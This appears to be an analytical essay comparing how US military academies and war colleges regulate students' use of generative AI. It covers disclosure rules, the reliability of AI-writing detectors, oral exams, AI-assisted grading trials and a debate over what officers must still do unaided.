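Students at Marine Corps University may use AI when their instructions do not mention it. At The Citadel, South Carolina's military college, students in the same position often may not. The Citadel's *Generative AI Course Policies* gives instructors three templates, labeled red, yellow and green. A red course forbids generative AI at every stage, including brainstorming, outlining and polishing. A yellow course allows it only for tasks the professor has specifically approved. A green course allows it throughout but discourages copying and pasting, and requires students to explain how they used it.

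The red template has no space for instructors to explain why they are banning AI. After a forum on AI and honor, The Citadel (2025) reported that some of its faculty do not allow generative AI in their classes. Under this system, they only have to choose a color to impose that ban, which is easier than at Quantico but probably makes cadets more likely to resent it.

West Point falls in between. The dean's guidance on AI is an appendix to the academy's rules on documenting academic work, known as the DAAW. *Generative AI Guidance Faculty* (Mullooly, 2024) presents the part for instructors, who must tell cadets how they may use AI in the course and state explicitly when an assignment's learning objectives require a ban. The sample ban includes the reason that the final paper tests whether cadets can synthesize and express complex ideas independently. West Point thus suggests by example that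 instructors explain a ban, which the Marines require. It also accepts a simpler kind of reason, since the sample doesn't mention combat or broken networks.

If a course has to announce its bans on AI, then AI use seems to be allowed when no ban is announced. But West Point (2025) summarized the same guidance in a library notice as leaving AI use to the professor's discretion, which could mean that a cadet needs approval first. Under the cadet section of West Point's *Generative AI Guidance from the DAAW*, anyone who is unsure has to ask the instructor, which works if cadets realize that the rule is unclear.

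The Virginia Military Institute, a state college whose cadets live under an honor code, wants every syllabus to state its rules on AI. Its *Generative AI Task Force for Academics Report* (2026), which the dean approved in August, came from a group of nine. Two were cadets, one of them an assistant prosecutor on the Honor Court. The institute supports using and experimenting with AI within the honor code and each department's rules. From January 2027, every syllabus must include a completed template that lists uses of AI and marks each one as allowed or not allowed, with space for notes. Departments set the rules, and instructors can change them for a course if the department head agrees.

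The template is an almost empty table, so its value will depend on what departments write in it. Its advantage over the Air Force Academy's scale is that an instructor can allow feedback on a draft but forbid brainstorming without having to match that combination to a level. But a cadet taking six courses may have to remember six different lists.

National Defense University in Washington, which teaches mostly senior officers and officials, has a university-wide instruction on AI. The *Student Handbook* (2026) of the College of International Security Affairs, one of the university's five colleges, summarizes it. The university encourages "responsible and transparent use" of generative AI, while the college requires everything a student submits for credit or evaluation to be the student's own original work. The handbook does not sort uses into permitted and forbidden ones, but students can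 ask their professors. This leaves much to students' judgment, and a colonel who last wrote a graded paper fifteen years ago may know no better than a cadet whether an AI-edited paragraph is still original.

### What students have to disclose

All six schools require disclosure in most circumstances, but how much they require varies widely. Marine Corps University students have to cite AI output they borrow directly and disclose "functional use", which presumably covers things like having AI criticize or reorganize a draft. Virginia Military Institute cadets document AI help in the same Help Received statement they use for help from people. The Citadel requires students to disclose AI use at any stage of their work and warns that failing to do so may be an honor violation.

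Requirements for documenting AI use can vary widely within one school. Under the sample syllabus wording in the United States Military Academy Library's *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, West Point instructors can ask for a short AI use statement, an appendix with the prompts and the resulting text, or a log of every exchange. The most demanding version is a running commentary on how AI shaped the cadet's thinking.

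A short account of who did what can be more useful to an instructor than a long log. Forty pages of prompts and answers may show who did the thinking, but an instructor with thirty papers to grade is unlikely to read them. A statement that only names the tool is no better, because "I used Gemini" could describe any essay from level 1 to level 5. A student could instead write, "I chose the argument and wrote the first draft. Gemini pointed out that I had ignored oil, and I added the fourth paragraph after checking the production figures." This takes ten seconds to read and describes the order in which things happened, which is most of what the instructor needs. USAFA asks for something similar at level 4, where cadets have to specify both what AI contributed and how they revised or evaluated it.

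The Virginia task force wants cadets to document AI help "clearly and fully", but its disclosure of its own AI use is vague. In a note at the end of its report, the task force says that Microsoft Copilot reviewed the writing and organization, but it doesn't say whether Copilot only corrected punctuation or also rearranged the recommendations.

Vague rules about permitted use also discourage candid disclosure. A student at Quantico who honestly writes "AI suggested my thesis" may be confessing to having replaced her foundational analysis, so she has an incentive to write "AI assisted with brainstorming" instead. Level 5 at the Air Force Academy does not have this problem, because cadets there may submit whatever they disclose. Schools that want candid statements should probably decide in advance that a student who fully describes a borderline use will at worst have to redo the work.

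Students sometimes do not know they have anything to disclose. The Virginia task force noted that an ordinary Google search now uses AI, and library resources increasingly do too. Taken literally, The Citadel's rule would require an AI disclosure on nearly every paper that involved a web search. In a red course, where the ban covers even preliminary work, a cadet who reads the AI summary above the search results has arguably broken the ban. No sensible instructor would pursue that, but cadets under an honor code have reason to want the rule to match what the instructor means.

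An act required by one syllabus can be misconduct under another. One of the West Point samples requires cadets to "substantially modify" any AI-generated content before they submit it. In the Air Force Academy's engineering course, a cadet who edits AI output and submits it as her own commits misconduct. Each rule makes sense in its own setting, since the West Point sample is for a course that allows AI to help produce assignments. But cadets learn opposite habits from the two rules, and officers from both academies will later serve on the same staffs.

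### What students may put into the tool

Schools also limit what information students may enter into AI tools. West Point's guidance bars cadets from entering controlled unclassified information into any generative AI tool. Marine Corps University's letter, issued after the official platform GenAI.mil opened, allows this on that platform but still bars classified, personal and health information.

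Copyright rules may also skew the advice students get from AI. At Quantico, students may upload government publications and public-domain works without restriction, but they must check the publisher's license and copyright law before uploading articles from subscription databases such as JSTOR. A hurried student will therefore find it easier to give the model official doctrine than scholarship that criticizes it. If she then asks for the best argument on a question, the answer may lean toward the official view simply because of licensing.

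### When the school itself uses AI

Some rules apply to decisions a school makes about its students. The Virginia Military Institute task force calls for a human in the loop in grading, discipline, academic standing and security, meaning that a person has to approve an automated system's output before it takes effect. AI should not be the "primary or sole arbiter" of a grade. The task force also recommends ways to override automated systems and training in how far to trust them.

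A rule against AI being the "primary" judge would prohibit some decisions that a rule against its being the "sole source" would allow. Suppose an administrator at Quantico has to decide whether to give an extension to a student with a family emergency. A model recommends refusal and cites a regulation. The administrator confirms that the cited paragraph exists, then refuses. This appears to satisfy the Marine Corps's "sole source" rule because the regulation was also a source, even though only the model weighed the student's circumstances.

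West Point Press' *Policy on the Acceptable Use of Super Intelligence (SI)* is stricter still. It covers the academy's publishing house rather than its classrooms, and uses the administration's new name for AI. The press promises not to use AI for peer review, copyediting, layout or editorial decisions. But its outside reviewers may use AI as long as it is not their only source of feedback, so AI could still considerably influence what the press publishes.

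### The rules side by side

| School | Default | Who sets the limit | Disclosure | What students may not do | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps University | AI permitted | Faculty and directors, with written reasons | Cite borrowed output and disclose functional use | Replace their own foundational analysis, critical thought or expression | From a letter of admonishment to disenrollment, with possible military discipline |
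| College of International Security Affairs | Responsible use encouraged, original work required | University and college | Cite all AI tools, including for translation | Present AI content as their own | Up to dismissal |
| West Point | Varies by course | Instructor | Acknowledge AI use | Use AI content without attribution, or where the course bans it | Unattributed use is plagiarism; no specific penalty in the AI guidance |
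| USAFA | Varies by course; level 2 in the engineering course | Instructor, using the seven levels | Documentation statement at most levels | In the engineering course, submit work that AI produced even in part | In that course, a zero, a misconduct report or further discipline |
| Virginia Military Institute | AI permitted within department rules | Departments, and instructors with approval | Help Received statement | Anything the course template forbids; leave AI help undocumented | Dismissal for an honor offense |
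| The Citadel | Varies by course | Instructor, using three colors | Disclose AI use at any stage | Anything the course color forbids; leave AI use undisclosed | Treated as plagiarism, possibly an honor violation |

All six schools are American, and their rules do not consistently loosen as students get older. A green course at The Citadel gives cadets more freedom than the National Defense University's demand for original work seems to give a colonel, even though cadets are less able to notice bad advice. Marine Corps University applies one default to students who differ by twenty years of experience.

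The penalties differ more than the prohibitions do. Marine Corps University can choose among a letter, a failing mark and expulsion, so a board can respond proportionately to a borderline case. The Virginia Military Institute has a single-sanction honor system, in which a cadet found guilty has to leave. The task force raised this as an objection to AI detectors, which make mistakes, but it applies equally to vague rules, because a panel with an unclear case must either dismiss the cadet or impose no penalty. This is a good argument for the January template, provided that departments fill it in carefully.

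### An outline that the student then argues for

Whether a student's use of AI is allowed often depends on how the school's rule is worded. For example, a Marine major has to write a paper on whether to store fuel and ammunition on Pacific islands before a war. She asks a model for an outline and gets five supporting points and a thesis that a few large depots invite attack while many small ones do not. She then reads for two weeks, finds her own evidence, drops a point that the evidence does not support, and writes every sentence herself.

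Marine Corps University's letter can be read as either allowing or forbidding what the major did. It presents brainstorming as a legitimate use of AI, and the major tested the argument and made the final judgment. But refining means improving something a human wrote, and the major had nothing to refine when the model produced its outline. A thesis with its supporting points also looks a lot like foundational analysis. The stricter reading is probably right, because students have to be the "primary drivers" of the inquiry, and here the model chose the direction. A reasonable board could still decide that the letter allows it.

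Other schools' rules would settle the case faster, though not always for good reasons. The Air Force Academy's scale places AI outlines at level 4, so the major would break the rules of a level 2 course. She would have followed those rules if she had instead asked AI for ten possible theses, picked this one and worked out the five points herself. The Citadel forbids AI outlines in red courses, allows them in green ones and lets the professor decide in yellow ones. West Point Press lets authors explore ideas with AI but not present AI-generated arguments or conclusions as their own, so as an author there she would probably break its rules.

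The Virginia Military Institute gives users six questions to ask themselves, beginning with whether AI is supporting the development of their own thinking or replacing it. The major could honestly answer "supporting", since she learned a great deal in those two weeks. But self-checks work best when users can observe the answer, and she could not easily know what she would have thought without the outline.

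Suppose instead that the major writes the first outline herself and argues for large depots. Feedback from the model persuades her that an enemy could easily find and destroy them, so she switches to the model's thesis about small depots and rewrites the paper in her own words. This looks like level 3 feedback, and most of the rules would allow it with disclosure. Yet she ends up with the same thesis, from the same source, as if she had started with the model's outline, and she may have spent less time testing it.

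It still makes some sense to favor the student who writes first. She can compare the advice with her own view, and an instructor can compare the final paper with her first outline. But the rules should not lead students to think that an early draft makes everything afterward their own work, since a student could write a careless outline in five minutes just to give the model something to "improve".

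### Summaries, translations and agents

Another student writes all of his own analysis but bases it on AI summaries of ten books he never opened. Nothing in Marine Corps University's letter clearly forbids this, and the Air Force Academy classes summarizing readings as a level 1 use, one step above using no AI. His reasoning may be entirely his own, but the summaries determined which facts he could reason about. The second Virginia self-check question comes closest to covering this case, because it asks whether the user consulted the instructor's materials before turning to AI. If the ten books were on the reading list, he would have to answer no.

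Military schools teach many foreign officers, and their rules differ on AI translation. At the College of International Security Affairs, an officer who writes a paper in Spanish and has AI translate it must cite the tool, and the handbook treats translation as an ordinary use. At Quantico, the letter forbids replacing one's own "expression". That could rule out the translation, since AI would have produced every English sentence, even though the officer did all the analysis. It seems unlikely that the university meant to ban this. On the Air Force Academy's scale, the translated text would be AI-generated, which level 3 excludes, so the officer would need level 4, the same level as someone who had AI draft the argument.

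The rules give the least guidance on AI agents. Marine Corps University defines agentic AI in its glossary but does not mention it in the policy itself. Students may not use AI to automate assignments, so an agent may not write the whole paper. But suppose a student has an agent search for sources, discard two hundred, keep twelve, and arrange them under headings. She reads the twelve and writes the paper herself. She has not automated the assignment, and she could truthfully disclose that AI helped find sources. If the best argument against her thesis was among the discarded sources, neither she nor her instructor would know. A better rule would require students to keep the list of rejected sources and look through at least some of them, which would take an hour and give them a chance to disagree with the agent's selection.

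## How can a school check that the thinking was the student's own?

A student who keeps her agent's list of rejected sources at least has something to show an instructor, but most students hand in only the finished paper. Schools can search that paper for traces of AI, but assessing the student directly works better.

### What detectors pick up

AI detectors are programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. Developers train most of them on large collections of human and AI writing, and some also measure how predictable the wording is.

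Many objections to AI detectors go back to a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who ran 91 English essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 percent of the essays as AI-written. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6 percent, so actual AI help made the essays less likely to be flagged. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), which describes the experiment, rightly warns that the result may not hold for current detectors.

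The best current AI detectors are much better than earlier ones. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 passages that 99 published authors wrote before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4 percent, mostly fiction. All three caught nearly every passage that an AI model wrote from a prompt of a few words. When the model imitated a particular author's style, they missed 10 to 18 percent of the passages, and about a quarter or more of those in scientific writing.

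The choice of detector matters a great deal. The University of Chicago research brief *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (BFI, 2025) put Pangram's error rates near zero, while open-source detectors misclassified up to 78 percent of human text. Results also go out of date quickly. CELT, a teaching center at the University of Kentucky, warns faculty that detectors' performance can shift in much less than a semester as new AI models come out.

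It is less clear whether foreign officers are still more likely to be wrongly flagged. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British education think tank HEPI, says errors remain worst for students who learned English later. But Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program and found no such gap. They could check this because half of the admissions cycles they studied came before ChatGPT. A school with many foreign students should probably run the same check on its own pre-ChatGPT papers before relying on either finding.

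Even a more accurate detector could not check the thinking that most schools' rules are about, because it responds to wording. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an AI model either polish each of 642 published abstracts or write a new one from the article. Two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, flagged none of the untouched abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of the polished ones, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 percent. When the researchers ran the polished and AI-written versions through software that disguises AI text, the detectors flagged fewer than 4 percent.

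These were abstracts rather than student essays, and the polishing went further than fixing grammar, but it was close to what Marine Corps University allows as "refining". A student at Quantico who follows that rule could easily set off a detector, while one who takes a thesis from a model and writes every sentence herself would not. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) reports that most detectors struggle with essays that a person and an AI model wrote together. Military schools now encourage essays of this kind.

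### How many flagged students are innocent

If 100 of 1,000 essays break the rules, a detector that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest will flag 90 guilty students and 45 innocent ones. A third of the flagged students are therefore innocent. The 5 percent false positive rate applies to the 900 honest students, a much larger group than the 100 who broke the rules, so it doesn't mean that a flagged student is 95 percent likely to be guilty, as people often assume.

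The answer depends on how common cheating is (the base rate) as well as on the detector.

| Essays that break the rules, out of 1,000 | Honest essays wrongly flagged | Guilty students flagged | Innocent students flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 450 | 25 | 5% |
| 100 | 5% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 20 | 5% | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 90 | about 5 | about 6% |
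| 20 | 0.6% | 18 | about 6 | about 25% |

A flag is therefore less reliable when an honor code reduces cheating. If only 20 of 1,000 cadets cheat, nearly three quarters of the flags in this example fall on honest cadets.

Assuming that detectors wrongly flag 5 percent of human texts is too pessimistic for the best ones, so the table also has rows for 0.6 percent. That figure is a cautious reading of Epoch AI's result, which was no mistakes on 495 passages. A detector with a 0.6 percent error rate would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score on that many passages, so the result does not rule out a rate that high.

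A detector would flag even more honest students if the school allowed AI editing. If 300 of the 900 honest students had a model polish their prose with their instructor's permission, the detector would flag between 114 and 240 of them at the rates Karr and colleagues found, which is more than the 90 rule-breakers.

A second detector helps less than one might expect, because detectors tend to make the same mistakes. In the 2023 experiment, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 essays. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about three at most.

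An instructor's suspicion is even weaker evidence. Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers to judge essays, about half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. Of the essays the officers thought were probably AI-written, about a third were human by that measure. If instructors did equally well on the 1,000 essays above, they would suspect roughly 70 of the students who used AI and 300 of those who didn't. They might do better, since they know how their students usually write.

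### One penalty

Wrongly flagging a student's work does more harm at some schools than at others. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) describes a University of Houston-Downtown student who received an F over suspected AI use and won on appeal. A grade is fairly easy to correct, but at the Virginia Military Institute, where dismissal is the only penalty for an honor offense, a cadet whom the honor court wrongly convicts loses a degree, a commission and probably most of their friends.

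The Virginia Military Institute task force argued that detectors produce "potentially unjust and self-defeating results" in such a system. It also called them "neither accurate nor reliable" by all measures, which is no longer true of the best ones. (The works on detection listed in its report date from 2023 and 2024.) But its argument about the penalty still applies to better detectors. In the table's fourth row, about one in eighteen flagged cadets is innocent, a rate that might be tolerable if a flag led to a conversation but is far too high for expulsions. "Self-defeating" seems right too, since honor courts rely on cadets to report each other, and cadets who have seen a friend expelled over a score may stop doing so.

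The Marine Corps' distance-education college adopted a policy in 2024 that relied on detection software. Such software is understandably attractive to a college whose instructors may never meet their students. Marine Corps University's June 2026 university-wide letter does not mention detectors. *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (Chopra, 2026) reported in October that civilian universities have been moving away from the software.

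### Asking students to disclose

Disclosure statements take almost no effort and can cover AI use that leaves no trace in the wording, such as taking a thesis from a chatbot. They work only if students are honest and recognize what they took from the AI.

In the admissions study, a signed statement alone did not stop most applicants to a civilian program from using generative AI. From 2023, applicants had to sign that they had not used it, but in 2025, 56 percent submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classed, with high confidence, as mainly AI-written. The share is presumably lower at a military academy, where cadets live alongside the people they would be deceiving and can be expelled for it.

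The same study suggests why a student might hide AI use even where it is allowed. Admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they believed were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for the essays' quality and for whether AI had really written them. That program banned AI, so some hostility was reasonable. But if instructors react the same way in a course that permits AI, a student who discloses using it will get a lower mark than one who hides it. A school could test for this by giving two groups of instructors the same paper, with a disclosure statement attached for only one group. To guard against it, the school could have instructors read the statement only after they decide on a mark.

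A severe penalty gives students more reason to disclose uses that are clearly allowed, and more reason to hide those that might be offenses.

The AI in a word processor is as easy to overlook as the AI in a search engine. A cadet may let a program the school installed on her laptop rewrite a clumsy paragraph, think of it as a better spell-checker, and leave it out of her statement. If a detector then flags the paragraph, she appears to have used AI and lied about it.

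It would be better to ask students how software affected their work than to tell them to disclose everything. An instructor could ask whether any software suggested the main argument, chose sources, or wrote sentences that the student kept. A cadet can answer these questions without knowing which of her programs contain AI. If students had to disclose everything, they would all write that AI "may have been used in searching and editing", and the instructor would learn nothing.

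### Drafts and logs

Karr and colleagues want schools to look at drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's own explanation, rather than a detector score alone. A revision history shows how a document grew, for example over three evenings of false starts and deleted paragraphs, or in a single paste of 2,000 words.

Neither pattern is strong evidence of whether a student cheated. A student who pasted in text may have written it in another program, and a student who cheated can retype an AI essay slowly or ask a model for a rough first draft. Logs of AI conversations are also incomplete, because each log covers only one tool. An instructor who reads a student's whole GenAI.mil history won't see what she asked another chatbot on her phone.

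Drafts are more useful for clearing a student of cheating than for proving that she cheated. A student who wrote her own paper usually has notes and early versions without having planned to keep them, while a cheat has to think of forging them in advance. A school that told students at the start of the school year to save their drafts would give honest students a defense with little effort. It should not treat missing drafts as evidence of cheating, since some people write a paper in one sitting.

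### Supervised examinations and wargames

The surest way to know that a student worked alone is to give a supervised exam with no devices. Such an exam tests what she can recall and argue quickly, but not whether she can spend two weeks on a hard problem and change her mind partway through, which is closer to what a staff officer does.

South Korea's Air Force Academy holds "honor exams" with no supervisor in the room, on the principle that cadets should be honest without being watched. In July 2026 it received a report that a third-year cadet had used AI to cheat in a June final. Investigators found a photograph of the exam paper on the cadet's phone. The cadet admitted to cheating with the phone but would not explain how, and the academy expelled the cadet in September, according to 김 (2026), in *명예 시험 도중 AI로 부정행위 저지른 '사관학교' 생도가 결국 맞닥뜨린 '결말'*.

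신 (2026) reported in *감독관 없는 시험, 명예도 없었다… ‘시험지 촬영’ 공사 생도, 퇴교 처분* that the academy expelled the cadet for breaking the honor-exam rules. The academy never confirmed that the cadet used AI, and it didn't need to in order to expel them. A rule against phones is much easier to enforce than a rule against AI, because a photograph can prove the breach. The academy did not investigate anyone else, despite talk among cadets that others had done the same, so nobody knows how common the practice was.

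American war and staff colleges will soon rely more on this kind of assessment. An order of 9 November 2026 replaces subjective seminar grading with standardized wargames and comprehensive exams at the end of each course, according to Newsroom America's *Hegseth Orders Sweeping Overhaul of Military Education to Refocus on Combat Lethality* (2026).

A student cannot bring a finished answer to a live wargame, because the opponent has not moved yet. In the river-crossing exercise, an instructor could have the enemy shift its reserve toward the northern bridge on the second turn and watch whether the major notices, how long she takes, and what she gives up to respond. But a poor decision can still win through luck, and because officers usually play in teams, a quiet student may rely on a good teammate's thinking. The game also shows unaided thinking only if the school keeps AI out of it. Students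 at the Army's staff college have built an AI-enabled wargame, which the U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* presents as practice in working with the technology. That is a sensible exercise too, but a school would have to decide whether it is grading unaided thinking or skill in working with AI.

### Oral examinations

The US Army War College has given its students oral exams since the 2013 academic year. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes the exam, which takes 90 minutes, in person and without books, before faculty who have not taught the student. The examiners choose three questions from a list of twelve that the student has seen in advance. For each question, the student makes a few notes, speaks for five minutes, then answers follow-up questions for ten minutes. To pass, the student needs at least a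 B in each of integrating the course's concepts, strategic thinking and communication. A student who fails tries again with different examiners, and a second failure goes to a review board.

Because students know the twelve questions in advance, they could have AI write excellent opening answers and memorize them. Examiners therefore rely mostly on follow-up questions to check whether the thinking is the student's own. A student who has memorized an argument about deterrence will struggle when a colonel asks why deterrence failed in a case she has never considered.

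In February and March 2026, faculty panels gave the same kind of exam by voice to four AI models without course materials, and all four passed. One examiner thought Claude "definitely better than most students". The trial was small, and the examiners knew they were talking to machines. Still, an oral exam over a video link is no longer safe, because a student could have a model listening and feeding her answers. The exam still works as a check on the student if it is held in a room with only paper.

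Its main drawback is the faculty time it takes. With two examiners per student, a class of 300 would take 900 hours, which a school can manage once a year but not for every paper. For ordinary papers, a ten-minute defense may be enough. An instructor can ask the student why she dropped a point or what evidence would change her mind.

A good defense shows that the student understands the argument, but not that she came up with it. The major who took her thesis about small fuel depots from a model and then studied it for two weeks would defend it well. A school that mainly wants officers to understand strategy could be satisfied with that. If it wants to know whether she can form an estimate from scratch, it has to watch her do it on a new problem.

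### An AI examiner

The Army's staff college has tried to reduce the work of oral questioning by having AI do it. Lieutenant Colonel Anthony Joyce, who runs digital education there, described the experiment in Small Wars Journal's *The Socrates Project* (2026). More than 120 students in an elective on AI held a typed conversation with an agent called Socrates, which questioned them about their projects. Once a student's answers had earned a B, Socrates offered to write the two-page paper from those answers. The conversation counted for 90 percent of the grade and the paper for 10.

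This approach gets the incentives mostly right, since students gain little by having AI write a paper that it was going to write anyway. Instructors also saw far more of each student's reasoning, because the average conversation ran to 15 pages.

But a student can use a second AI to write the answers. Joyce let some students do so, and they pasted Socrates' questions into another tool and its answers back into the chat. He wrote that instructors could easily tell, because the pasted text was polished and the students' own typing was not. This may become harder, since AI tools can now add deliberate errors to their text, as the Virginia task force noted. The students he observed also had permission, so they had no reason to hide anything. The conversation would be a real examination if it were held in a supervised room, but when typed at home it is no better evidence than any other log.

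### The Athena trial

Socrates grew out of Athena, an agent that soldiers at the staff college built to help faculty grade exams. In a blind test, Athena graded fifty exams that faculty had already graded, and its marks were within five percentage points of theirs on 42 of the fifty. The average gap was 2.6 points, and the standard deviation of the differences was 3.7, according to Small Wars Journal's *AI-First Professional Military Education* (2026), also by Joyce.

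Marks of 82 and 78 count as agreement, though many schools would record them as a B and a C. Agreement within five points is also easy when nearly everyone gets a similar mark. The instructor's marks for the first group of Socrates students ran from 93 to 100, so a program that ignored the work and gave everyone 98 would have been within five points every time. Athena's fifty exams may have varied much more, in which case 84 percent is a good result, but Joyce did not report the spread of their marks. Nor did he report how often two faculty members grading the same exam would come within five points of each other. Athena is as good as a colleague if they do so 80 percent of the time, but not if they do so 98 percent of the time.

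Joyce also had Athena imitate fifty graders of five types, some strict and some lenient, and suggested that their disagreement measures uncertainty. But much of that disagreement comes from the instructions, since a simulated grader told to be lenient will give higher marks whether or not the essay is hard to judge. His other variation, running Athena on two companies' models, is better because nobody wrote the differences between the models into the instructions.

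The most useful result came before the test, when Athena found contradictory directions in some of the college's exam questions and grading rubrics. Students had been complaining about them, and faculty corrected them. Here AI was plainly an adviser, and people could check its claim by rereading the questions and rubrics.

### Grades before targets

Joyce argues more broadly that the military should try AI in grading before relying on it in the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. In both, someone identifies a paper or a possible target, applies written criteria, gets a recommendation from AI and makes the final decision. He finds it odd that an institution would trust AI to advise on killing but hesitate to let it advise on essays. If AI does badly on essays, the military will have learned this where mistakes do less harm. Faculty would also get hundreds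 of chances to practice questioning a machine's recommendation.

The case for testing is strong, but the Athena trial did not test the decision at issue, which is whether to accept or overrule the AI's mark. Nobody had to make that decision because the faculty had graded the exams before Athena did. A closer test would give instructors Athena's marks with a few deliberate errors among them and count how many they correct. Even then, a good result would apply only partly to battle. An enemy hides and sends false signals, whereas a student writes an essay to be read, and an instructor who has a doubt can put the essay aside until morning. Joyce acknowledged that battle is far more chaotic than a classroom.

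### Letting AI decide

There are reasonable arguments for AI grading. Instructors get tired, and two of them may mark the same paper quite differently. Army faculties often have thousands of analytical papers to grade each year, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Feedback may therefore arrive after students have begun the next assignment, when it is of little use to them.

For the second group of Socrates students, the staff college had a separate agent set the percentage grade, partly so that students could not talk Socrates into a higher one. Instructors spot-checked the conversations instead of reading them all. Students who disagreed with a grade could add a statement for the instructor to consider, but this is a weak safeguard because few students will object to a grade that is higher than they earned.

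Students could also ask for their current grade, and on average they did so three times. Most kept going until they reached 95. Joyce took this as a sign of motivation, and it probably was, but the students were also learning how to get high grades from an AI agent. That is an awkward lesson at a school that wants its graduates to be willing to overrule a machine. The agent's quirks also affect everyone who takes the course, not just the thirty students a human grader would have. And an instructor who no longer reads the papers stops finding out what the class has misunderstood.

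GARF, another Army tool, stays closer to an advisory role. It points out possible strengths and weaknesses in a student's essay but "does not provide a grade", according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. In a one-month trial in a distance-education department, graders got through 57 percent more work than their average over the previous five months, despite a staff shortage. That figure measures speed, not whether the feedback got better or worse. The tool can also still influence the grade, because a grader who has just read a list of six weaknesses is unlikely to give an A. To limit this, graders could read the essay and settle on a rough mark before checking the list for anything they missed, though they would save less time.

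Discipline calls for a stricter rule than grading because a wrong mark tends to average out among many others, while a wrong expulsion does not. The Virginia task force rightly wants human judgment in every disciplinary decision, but a board can easily meet that requirement without exercising much judgment. If it sees "98 percent AI-generated" and votes to convict because it can think of no other explanation, the software has in practice decided the case. A board can guard against this by writing out its reasons without mentioning the score. If it has no other evidence to cite, such as a phone photograph, a draft that doesn't match or an argument the cadet can't explain, it should acquit.

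## What must officers still be able to do without AI?

A supervised exam can show whether an officer can do something unaided, but a school must first decide which skills to test this way. Two American professors have debated this question publicly, and their stated answers differ widely.

### The argument between Lacey and Woessner

James Lacey, who teaches war studies at Marine Corps University, wants AI in every part of military education. In *Peering into the Future of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Classroom* (2025), he described a year in which he let students use it without limits. One team produced a 6,000-word essay on the Philadelphia campaign of 1777 almost entirely with AI. Another student had AI study Lacey's published writing and list likely oral exam questions, and the list included all four that he asked.

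Lacey thinks schools can't stop students from using AI and shouldn't want to. He believes officers will have AI do most of their professional writing, so he considers hours of writing instruction a poor use of a year meant for studying war. He also argues that a model available at any hour can improve critical thinking by challenging students' assumptions. He decided to stop assessing writing, though his students would still write, with heavy use of AI, and hand in their prompts so he could follow their thinking. He also planned to teach in groups of seven or eight, where he expected to see quickly who had mastered the material.

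Matthew Woessner, a dean at National Defense University, agreed that bans are unrealistic and that officers must learn to use AI. But in *A Guide to Collaborating With AI in the Military Classroom*, Woessner (2025) argued that he and Lacey use it well only because they can draw on decades of knowledge, which students who take shortcuts will never acquire. His "middle way" keeps AI in the curriculum and adds AI-free checkpoints throughout the year, such as handwritten exams, multiple-choice tests and class discussions. A year-end oral exam comes too late to keep students reading in the autumn.

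Lacey replied within a month in *Transitioning Professional Military Education to All AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). He pointed out that war college students are about 40 or older and that nearly all have worked without AI for their whole careers. They can already read and write, and they know that AI makes things up. He called the middle way "a disguised excuse to maintain the status quo", which was unfair because Woessner had said explicitly that colleges should not ban AI.

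Lacey and Woessner disagree less in practice than they seem to. Lacey also believes that critical thinking depends on a large store of knowledge, and he wants students to prove basic proficiency in each AI-taught module before they move on. His small groups could serve as Woessner's checkpoints if students left their devices outside, but Lacey mentions that students currently use AI during class to check what he says. The two mainly disagree about whether an officer still needs to read a long text, analyze it and write about it alone.

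Lacey's point about age is strong for today's war colleges, but it will eventually stop applying. West Point's class of 2029 was about 15 when ChatGPT came out and will reach the war colleges in the 2040s. Those officers may not learn the missing skills on the job, either. SCSP's *AI Potential Impact on the Army Officer Corps* estimates that existing AI tools could heavily affect as much as 64 percent of the daily workload in some of the 131 officer specialties it covers.

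Lacey's evidence that AI improves learning is weaker. He quoted students who felt it sharpened their thinking and cited a Harvard experiment in which, he wrote, physics students with an AI tutor learned in half the time and later retained twice as much. According to *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), that experiment found higher immediate gains, which don't show that students retained more. The tutor was also purpose-built, unlike the general chatbots most officers use.

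### What happens when the AI is taken away

The best-known experiment on the other side took place in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reports on nearly a thousand pupils who practiced math with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, a version with instructions meant to protect learning, or no AI. The trial covered about fifty classes and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

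During practice, the plain chatbot raised grades by 48 percent and the tutor version by 127 percent. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had practiced with the plain chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had AI. The tutor version largely removed this harm but didn't make pupils better at working alone. An instructor who saw only the practice grades would have misjudged both groups.

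Adults can show the same drop after a much shorter time. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, participants worked through eleven fraction problems, and some participants had an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The group that had the assistant earlier solved 71 percent of these, compared with 77 percent for the group that never had it.

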